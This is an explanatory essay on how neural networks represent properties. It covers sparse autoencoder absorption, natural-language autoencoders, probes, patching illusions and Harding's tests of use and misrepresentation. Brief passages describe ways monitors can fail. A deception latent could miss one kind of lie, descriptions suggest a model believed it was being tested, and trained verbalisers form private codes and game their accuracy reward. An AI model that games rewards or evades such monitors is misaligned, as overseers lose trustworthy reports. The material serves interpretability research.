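Larger autoencoders also merge features that smaller ones keep separate. If a network encodes shape and colour separately, as in Olah's compositional code, a large autoencoder may still have a latent for each combination. A red square then activates one latent instead of two, which reduces the penalty on activity. The autoencoder's latents therefore form a local code that the network doesn't use.

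Leask and colleagues found signs of such merging by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for Einstein into components including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's representations, but a smaller one for claims about a particular latent. Activation vectors can belong to several similarity classes at once, so a network could treat scientists alike for one purpose and texts about Einstein alike for another. Finding the Einstein latent in only one size of autoencoder doesn't show which of these groupings the network uses.

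### Silent on "short"

Even latents that appear in every training run can be misleading, because the shared objective can produce the same error each time. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words beginning with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and it also supplied the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

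The penalty on activity explains it. Let *s* be the direction for beginning with S and *t* a perpendicular direction for the word "short", both of length one, so that the vector for "short" is *s* + *t*. An autoencoder could rebuild this vector in two ways:

- Separate latents for *s* and *t*, each with an activation of 1, cost 2λ.
- One latent with the direction (*s* + *t*)/√2 and an activation of √2 costs 1.41λ.

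Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. The latent for S then must not activate on "short", which the encoder direction *s* − *t* achieves by giving 1 for other words beginning with S and 0 for *s* + *t*. The set of vectors that activate the latent is still a half-space, but it excludes "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one direction occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the size or the penalty did not remove it.

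An absorbed latent still passes the weak test for correlation. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, gives the example of a latent that is active for 95% of words beginning with S and inactive for an arbitrary 5%. When this latent is active, an initial S is much more likely. But if "short" is among the words it misses, the model can still spell it, and the model's activation vector extends along *s* as it does for other S words. The autoencoder causes the exception, so the set of words that activate the latent isn't the class that matters in the network. This is a danger for monitoring, because a latent for deception could work in every test and then stay inactive for one kind of lie that has its own latent.

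Taking the reading along the latent's decoder direction solves part of the problem. In the simulation, that direction was still *s* and only the encoder had the exception, so the reading along it is 1 for "short" as well. Chanin and colleagues also found that ordinary probes, trained on labelled words, identified first letters better than the best latent in any of the autoencoders. Where labels exist, an autoencoder may be more useful for suggesting what to look for than for detecting it.

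### Putting activations into words

A newer method dispenses with latents and describes each activation vector in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short phrases about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads the phrases and tries to produce the original vector. Training adjusts both to reduce

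|*a* − *r*(*z*)|²,

where *z* is the description and *r*(*z*) the vector rebuilt from it. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, gives the reason for the detour. Nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with.

This objective doesn't require the verbaliser to write readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train it on Claude-written summaries of the text that came before each activation. Later they penalise it for drifting too far from that style. On three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

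Šekrst and Geld argue that this measure shows only that a description identifies a vector, not that the description is correct. If the verbaliser wrote "sunny" for every vector that dogs produce, and the reconstructor learned to turn "sunny" back into such vectors, the reconstruction would be excellent and the description false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found this kind of failure in an artificial setting with known facts. Verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Rewarding the verbaliser for accurate statements didn't solve the problem, because the verbaliser raised its accuracy score by changing which sentences were counted.

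The objection applies to both conditions. Good reconstruction shows that vectors correlate with sentences, but not that they correlate with what the sentences are about. It also imposes its own similarity class. Vectors that share a description and are reconstructed well from it must all lie close to *r*(*z*), so the class is roughly a ball instead of a half-space. The ball's size depends on ordinary distance in state space, which is sensitive to the scale of the units.

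Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain invented details, which do not become rarer with training. They found broad themes more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recur across neighbouring words more reliable than claims that appear once. They also check their findings by other means. Descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. The faulty data are good evidence for those descriptions because they exist regardless of what the verbaliser writes.

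Descriptions of what a model believes are harder to check. Some said that Claude thought it was being tested, and these were more common in tests than in ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking only artificial wording or benchmark format would show the same pattern. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses questions with known answers, such as what the native language of an English essay's author is. It also asks the model directly, to find out whether the descriptions reveal anything the model can't or won't report.

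### Properties without names

All these methods depend on what people can put into words. A probe needs labels to begin with, and researchers judge latents by whether they can describe them. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this dependence may hide part of what models represent. They call a representation a "xeno-representation" when people have no adequate concept of what it represents.

Their first argument compares the number of possible sets of activation vectors with the number of possible descriptions. If a state space has infinitely many points, it has more sets than there are finite sentences, so some sets have no description. Real networks have finitely many states, but their sets can still vastly outnumber the short descriptions available. The layer with three units and ten activation levels each had 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰¹. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are only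 about 10²⁰⁰ texts of up to 100 characters, so almost none of the sets can have a description that short.

The count is correct, but most of these sets are arbitrary, as Pierucci and colleagues accept. They say only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinction that people lack.

Their second argument, about how researchers search, is stronger. They compare the search results so far with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. Networks could draw a vast range of distinctions, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones, such as sentiment, refusal and places. This may be because models learned from human writing, but it would also happen if the methods could detect little else.

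Pierucci and colleagues imagine a latent that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late step that alters a program's result, and a picture whose main object turns out to be background. "Broken expectation" roughly describes these cases, but the model might group them by something more exact. To find such structures, they propose looking for patterns that researchers can repeatedly locate and manipulate with consistent effects, but whose labels remain weak or keep changing.

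It is hard to tell whether a latent lacks a good label because people have no concept for it or because nobody has guessed the right one. Researchers thought that a neuron responding to cats and cars had no single meaning until Cammarata suggested a V shape. People can also coin new words once they notice what a group of examples has in common. Poor labels could equally mean that a latent is an accident of one training run, so the requirement that the pattern be repeatable is essential.

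A set of activation vectors could meet both conditions without anyone being able to name the property, since neither condition involves people. But to test the correlation condition, a researcher has to know which inputs have the property *P* without looking at whether they put the layer in *R*, because every set correlates perfectly with the property of producing activations in that set. People can check photographs for dogs. For a property without a name, the researcher would need another way to identify the inputs, such as a measurement of the music or program code, or a second network with different training that groups the same inputs together.

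## Whether the network must use the information

A network can have a state that meets both conditions but makes no difference to what the network does. Suppose *R* is lawfully correlated with dogs, and one unit in the next layer is active for exactly the vectors in *R*, so those vectors are alike in a way that the next layer responds to. If every connection out of that unit has a weight of zero, and no other unit responds to what the vectors share, removing the unit would not change the network's output. A probe could still find *R*, and a sparse autoencoder might have a latent for it.

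### Information, usability and use

Researchers disagree about whether such a state represents anything. Baker and colleagues distinguish three standards, which they call levels:

1. A state represents whatever it carries information about, coincidences aside.
2. A state represents something if the system could use it, because it carries information relevant to the system's goals in a format that later parts of the system could read.
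3. A state represents something if the system actually uses it, so that changing the state would change what happens later.

The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a lot of processing. Later visual areas put the same information into a form that a linear probe can decode. Processing a signal can lose information about its source but never add any, so the visual system can gain content only by the usability standard. That gain helps to explain why brains and networks have so many stages.

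A network may not use all the information available to it. In one kind of experiment, an animal watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Many neurons carry information about the movement of single dots or small groups. By the third standard, only the neurons that contribute to the judgement represent the direction of motion. Neuroscientists have changed monkeys' decisions in such tasks by manipulating a visual area called MT.

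There are good reasons to require only that activations carry information. Researchers can test for this without assuming anything about the system's goals, and can compare a network's layers without first deciding which ones matter. Information is also enough for some practical purposes. A doctor can learn about a patient's anxiety from their heart rate, whether or not the patient's brain uses that signal. A monitor could detect deception from activations in the same way, provided the correlation between them held wherever developers ran the monitor. A state that affects nothing today may also matter later. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who memorises the sounds of a foreign phrase and only later learns enough of the language to use it.

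However, information cannot explain error. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes, so that they reach left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about the object's position as before, because each position still produces a distinctive state. The person makes a mistake because a state caused by an object on the right now has effects that would suit an object on the left. The information standard is also very permissive. By that standard, green leaves represent past sunlight, and causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes.

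Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because they think each one suits different research. That is reasonable for the word "representation", but a claim that a network gave an answer *because* it represented something needs evidence that the network used that information. Researchers often publish weaker evidence. In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers said they thought of representations as states a system uses but published work that showed only usable information, and none reported the reverse.

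Use does not always have to show up in behaviour. A person may hold a telephone number in memory and never dial it. Baker and colleagues count an effect on another part of the system, such as memory, as a kind of use.

### Removing the information, then correcting it

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into experiments on language models. She proposes three criteria for a layer's activation vectors to represent a property. The vectors must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for a vector to misrepresent the property. She offers the criteria as components that different theories of content could share, not as a complete theory.

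The test for information is a probe that succeeds on inputs it was not trained on. If *L* is the probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, then

I(*Z*; *h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − *L*,

where *Z* is the property, *h* is the activation vector and H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the vector. A probe with a low enough error therefore guarantees that the vectors carry some information about the property.

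To test for use, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the network does worse. Suppose that a model has to continue "The man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. The hypothesis is that the model uses a representation of whether the subject is singular or plural. The test has four steps:

1. Train probes to read whether the subject is singular or plural from the activation vector.
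2. Change the vector so that these probes become less certain. A probe that gave 99% to "singular" had an uncertainty of 0.08 bits, and one that gives 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit.
3. Check that probes for other properties, such as tense, still give nearly the same readings.
4. Run the rest of the network on the changed vector.

If the model used the information, the intervention should weaken its preference for "is" over "are", perhaps to 50% each. Harding requires the output to get worse in the expected way. If the model instead gave 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", it might be doing worse at the task, but it would still be treating the subject as singular, which would suggest that the intervention had disturbed something else.

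The test for misrepresentation uses a different intervention, which moves the probes' readings towards the truth. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation vector so that probes for parts of speech move towards "noun", again leaving other readings alone. The distance from the truth is

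−log₂ Pr(noun),

where the probability is the one the probe gives. Raising it from 10% to 80% reduces the distance from 3.3 bits to 0.3. If BERT then becomes more confident that the sentence is grammatical, the original vector misrepresented the word. If its judgement does not change, the explanation is probably wrong, at least for that layer.

| Criterion | What the researcher does | Result that supports it |
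|---|---|---|
| Information | Trains a probe for the property | The probe succeeds on new inputs |
| Use | Makes the probes' readings uncertain | The output gets worse in a way that fits the property |
| Misrepresentation | Moves the probes' readings towards the truth | A wrong output improves in a way that fits the property |

This gives an experimental meaning to the requirement that representations can be wrong. It also distinguishes misrepresenting something from not representing it. A layer that carries no information about parts of speech does not misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb, because it does not represent parts of speech.

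A researcher could apply this test to the farm camera, whose network put a cow at night in the set *R* that usually goes with horses. The researcher would move the cow's activation vector until probes no longer classified it as a horse's. If the network then output "cow", the original state had misrepresented the animal. If the state's content had instead been *horse or cow at night*, it would have been accurate, and there would have been no error to correct.

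But this result depends on treating "cow" as the better answer. If someone had wanted a detector for horses and cows at night, the same change would have made the output worse. Harding knows this and stipulates the task, so her notion of representation is relative to that task. Her test therefore doesn't solve the disjunction problem on its own. It makes what a state means depend on what the network is supposed to do, which a theory such as teleosemantics has to explain.

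The interventions are also hard to carry out exactly. A probe is not part of the network, so nobody knows in advance how the network's later layers read a property. Harding therefore requires an intervention to work for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. In practice, a researcher can train several such probes and treat them as a sample.

Existing methods only approximate what Harding asks for. One method trains a linear probe, removes the activation vectors' components along the directions the probe relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that this can also remove information about other properties, because their directions may overlap with the removed ones, as some must in a superposed code. The method can also leave information about the target property behind, since a non-linear probe may still succeed afterwards.

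Another method replaces the activation vector with one from a second input that differs only in the property of interest. This avoids probes, but it assumes that the network represents the second input correctly, which a researcher investigating misrepresentation cannot take for granted. Sometimes no method can change the reading for one property without changing the reading for another. If a layer's readings for dogs and for grass always changed together, Harding would allow that there may be no fact about which of the two the layer represents.

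### Effects that have nothing to do with the content

The philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson argues that a state can correlate with something and affect behaviour without representing it. Heart rate, for example, rises lawfully with excitement, and a pounding heart can make a surgeon's hand unsteady. But the information that heart rate carries about excitement does not explain why the hand shakes. The hand would shake just as much if a drug had caused the pounding and heart rate had nothing to do with excitement.

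Something similar could happen in a network. Suppose bright photographs produce large activations throughout a layer, and large activations make every answer more confident. If most of the dog photographs were taken in sunny parks, the size of the activation vector will correlate with dogs. Shrinking the vector will change the network's answers about dogs, but it will change its answers about trucks and pianos just as much.

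A connection between the correlation and the effect is missing. The state should have its effect because that effect is appropriate when the property is present. Baker and colleagues make a related distinction for frogs. A stroke might change how a frog catches prey, but not because the stroke has any content about prey. But if an experimenter stimulated the right neurons and the frog snapped at a worm that was not there, the neurons' content would explain the snap.

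Harding's requirement that outputs change in the expected way excludes the case of the bright photographs, because a representation of dogs should not affect answers about pianos. It may not exclude every such case, since the researcher decides what to expect and a vague expectation is easy to satisfy. A stricter test would break the state's correlation with dogs but leave its effect on outputs in place. If the network's success at recognising dogs depends on that correlation, it should do worse on photographs where the correlation is broken.

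### Selective latents with small effects

Munigety compared the selectivity of a sparse autoencoder's latents with their effect on GPT-2 small's answers. The prompts were sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". For each of 16 names, Munigety found at least one latent that was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the repeated name. The selectivity ratio is the latent's average activation in the first case divided by its average activation in the second. To measure a latent's effect, Munigety removed its contribution from the activation vector and recorded how far the model's preference for the right name fell. This preference, measured as a difference between two scores, averaged about 3.7.

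Among the ten latents Munigety examined most closely, the latent for "Sid" had a ratio of 322 and an effect of only 0.34. The one for "Eve" had a ratio of 165 and an effect of 0.30. The latents for "Jane", "Tom" and "Mary" had the three largest effects, between 0.97 and 1.16, with ratios between 9 and 19. The correlation between ratio and effect was −0.56.

That figure is weak evidence that highly selective latents matter less in general. With only ten latents, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The least selective of the ten, for "Dan", also had a small effect (0.41). A ratio can be very large just because its denominator is close to zero, so a ratio of 322 may be a poor guide to how active the latent is when its name is the answer. But the experiment does show that selectivity is a poor substitute for measuring effects, since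 the two most selective latents had the two smallest effects.

Removing 15 of the name latents together lowered the average preference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time. Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it, because the network has other ways to carry the name. The 15 latents accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activation vectors, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder, so a probe might still have decoded the name from what was left. If so, the experiment removed only part of the vehicle and did not test use in Harding's sense.

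When Munigety reworded the sentences to begin "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed", the latents stayed active, but their average effect fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The effect of the latent for "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The attention head that contributes most to the right answer worked almost as well in the reworded sentences. Copying its output from a prompt with one pair of names into a prompt with another pair transferred 96% of the difference in the model's preference, compared with 102% with the original wording.

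So a latent can correlate with a name in two kinds of sentence even though the network uses that information in only one of them. This matters less for a monitor, which only has to detect the name, than for someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by changing the latent.

### Truth that a probe can read and the model cannot

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found a larger gap between what a probe could read and what models answered. The study included 748 pairs of negated statements about cities. Each pair had one true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and one false statement. Laubrock asked language models whether each statement was true, and trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the activation vector at the end of the prompt.

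Two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered "False" to almost everything before developers fine-tuned them to act as assistants. Laubrock therefore measured how strongly they preferred "True" to "False" and tested whether this preference was stronger for true statements. The percentages are how often a true statement scored higher than a false one, so guessing would give 50%.

| | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
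|---|---|---|
| Probe for negated statements, before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| Model's own preference, before fine-tuning | 71% | 27% |
| Probe for negated statements, after fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| Model's own preference, after fine-tuning | 99% | 100% |

The vectors carried perfect information about truth all along, in a form a linear probe could read. By the first two of Baker and colleagues' standards, both models represented whether the statements were true. But they made little use of this information in their answers, and Apertus usually ranked the statements the wrong way round. Two other models of similar size, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, ranked every pair correctly even before fine-tuning, so the errors were not due to model size.

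Another probe suggests what had gone wrong. Laubrock trained it on statements without "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and then applied it to the negated ones. Before fine-tuning, it scored the true statement higher only 18% of the time in OLMo 2 and 16% in Apertus. Its direction seems to have encoded whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the negation. Without "not", a statement is true exactly when they do, so a researcher who tested only such statements would have labelled the direction "truth". Laubrock did not check statement by statement whether the models' answers followed this direction. After fine-tuning, the same probe was right 69% of the time in OLMo 2 and 98% in Apertus, so true statements with and without "not" had become more alike.

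Laubrock attributes the original models' failure to how they read information rather than how they represent it. This explanation fits Apertus better than OLMo 2. Laubrock copied activation vectors from the fine-tuned version of each model into the original version, one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. In Apertus, copying the vectors for the statement itself transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while copying those for the words after the statement transferred nearly all of it by layer 10. In OLMo 2, copying the vectors for the statement transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12. The later layers were still the original ones, so they could already use information about negation if it arrived in the right form.

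Linear probes are a common test of whether a network can use information, but OLMo 2 shows that a probe may decode information from a form the network can't use.

Laubrock's main experiments asked models whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Probes again did well, scoring the AI text higher than the human text about 83% of the time for short chat messages and 97% for newspaper articles. The models' own preferences were often close to chance or below it, and fine-tuning made them worse on average. Laubrock found that the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true but none to judge who had written a text.

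This suggested that training examples determine how a model uses what it encodes, and Laubrock tested the idea. He trained versions of OLMo 2 on the same 20,000 conversations, plus about 2,000 judgements of news texts with either correct or random labels. With correct labels, the models ranked new newspaper articles correctly about 94% of the time and textbook summaries 84%, compared with roughly 50% for random labels. But on chat messages, correct labels reduced the figure from 44% to 34%. The signs of AI writing in news differed from those in chat, so the models applied a correlation they had learned from news where it no longer held.

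A small amount of further training can thus lead a network to use information that it previously ignored. This gives developers a reason to care about unused information, even if they would not call it a representation. It is also a reason to specify the model version and the task when making a claim about use. Before fine-tuning, Apertus did not use its information about negation to answer the question correctly, but it may have used that information to predict text in other settings.

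### Patching a pathway the network does not use

Evidence of use comes mainly from interventions, and these can mislead too. A common one is patching, in which researchers copy activations from one input to another. They often patch only the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction, because copying the whole vector would also change every other property. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that this can produce an effect through a pathway the network does not normally use.

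A layer of two units is enough to see how. The first unit has an activation of 1 for dogs and 0 for trucks, but its outgoing weight is zero. The second has an outgoing weight of 1, but its activation is 0 for every photograph. The layer therefore contributes nothing to the answer, and the network recognises dogs by some other route. Now consider the direction

*v* = (0.71, 0.71),

which combines the two units. The dog's vector is (1, 0) and extends 0.71 along *v*. The truck's vector is (0, 0) and extends 0. If a researcher gives the truck's vector the dog's extent along *v*, it becomes (0.5, 0.5). The next layer then receives 0.5 from the second unit, which it never does for a real photograph. If that input favours the answer "dog", the patch will make the network more likely to call the truck a dog.

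The direction *v* seems to pass every test, although no single part of the layer both correlates with dogs and affects the answer. The direction correlates with dogs because of the first unit, which affects nothing, and changing it affects the answer because of the second unit, which carries no information.

Harding's check on other properties would not necessarily catch this. The second unit has the same activation for every photograph, so using it would not have helped any probe, and no probe's output would have to change. She does warn that an intervention can push a vector far from its usual values and cause strange behaviour. A simpler check is to copy the dog's whole vector into the truck's place. In the example, this has no effect, because the second unit stays at 0. If part of a vector has a larger effect than the whole, the researcher should suspect that the patch has created a state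 that does not occur naturally.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, on the same name-completion task that Munigety used. Patching one direction in a layer had a substantial effect, although patching the whole layer had very little. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did not have this problem, so their result casts doubt on particular uses of patching rather than on the method as a whole.

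Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered some explanations that researchers would want to accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Whichever side is right, patching along *v* in the two-unit example suggests that the network uses *v* to recognise dogs, which it never does.

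### Unlimited maps

Patching along a direction assumes that the vehicle is a direction. Some networks may encode properties in curved or more complicated ways, so researchers might want an algorithm to search for codes of any form. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues showed what happens if that search has no limits.

They studied a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose that the algorithm first works out whether a photograph shows a dog and then combines this with other facts to reach an answer. The test works as follows:

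1. Find a reversible map φ that rewrites each activation vector as a new list of numbers, in which the first number should stand for whether there is a dog.
2. Rewrite the vectors for two photographs and replace the first number in one list with the first number from the other.
3. Use φ in reverse to turn the altered list back into an activation vector, and run the rest of the network on it.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would have given after the same replacement.

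If φ can only rotate the state space, the first number is the vector's extent along some direction, and the test is a form of patching. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible map, it can align any network with any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also tried this on language models with random weights and found maps that passed the test 100% of the time for an algorithm that completes sentences with the right name, although the models themselves cannot do this.

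The reason is that an unlimited map can do the computation that the network was supposed to do. The network only has to meet two conditions. It must produce different vectors for different inputs, so that φ can identify each photograph from its vector and supply whatever information about it the algorithm requires. Each possible answer must also have some activation vector that leads to it, so that φ in reverse can turn every altered list into a vector that gives the answer the algorithm requires.

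This brings back the problem of arbitrary sets. If the map φ can take any form, the set of vectors whose first number under φ stands for "dog" can be as scattered as *D*, the collection of every vector that dogs produce. Unlike *D*, this set is supported by evidence from interventions, because exchanging the first number changes the output exactly as it should if the network were using a representation of dogs. Requiring use as well as correlation is therefore not enough to exclude arbitrary sets. We also need the similarity condition to limit which vectors can count as the same vehicle.

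The right limit is harder to determine. Allowing only linear maps excludes the trick and has some justification, since a single unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. But it could also exclude real vehicles, such as activations that encode a property by their distance from a point. Sutter and colleagues argue that once researchers give up linearity, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

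Harding has to make the same choice when she says which probes could plausibly stand in for the later layers. She suggests that the probes should usually be linear and no larger than necessary, but she regards the full answer as an open problem. Her test for use therefore already contains a similarity condition, because in allowing a probe she makes a claim about which vectors the later layers could treat alike.

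The network's architecture can help determine whether it uses a particular grouping of vectors. If a map needs many layers to compute that grouping, but the network's next layer can only take weighted sums and set the negative ones to zero, then the next layer alone cannot respond to the grouping. A researcher who still thinks the network uses it should be able to identify the later layers that complete the computation.
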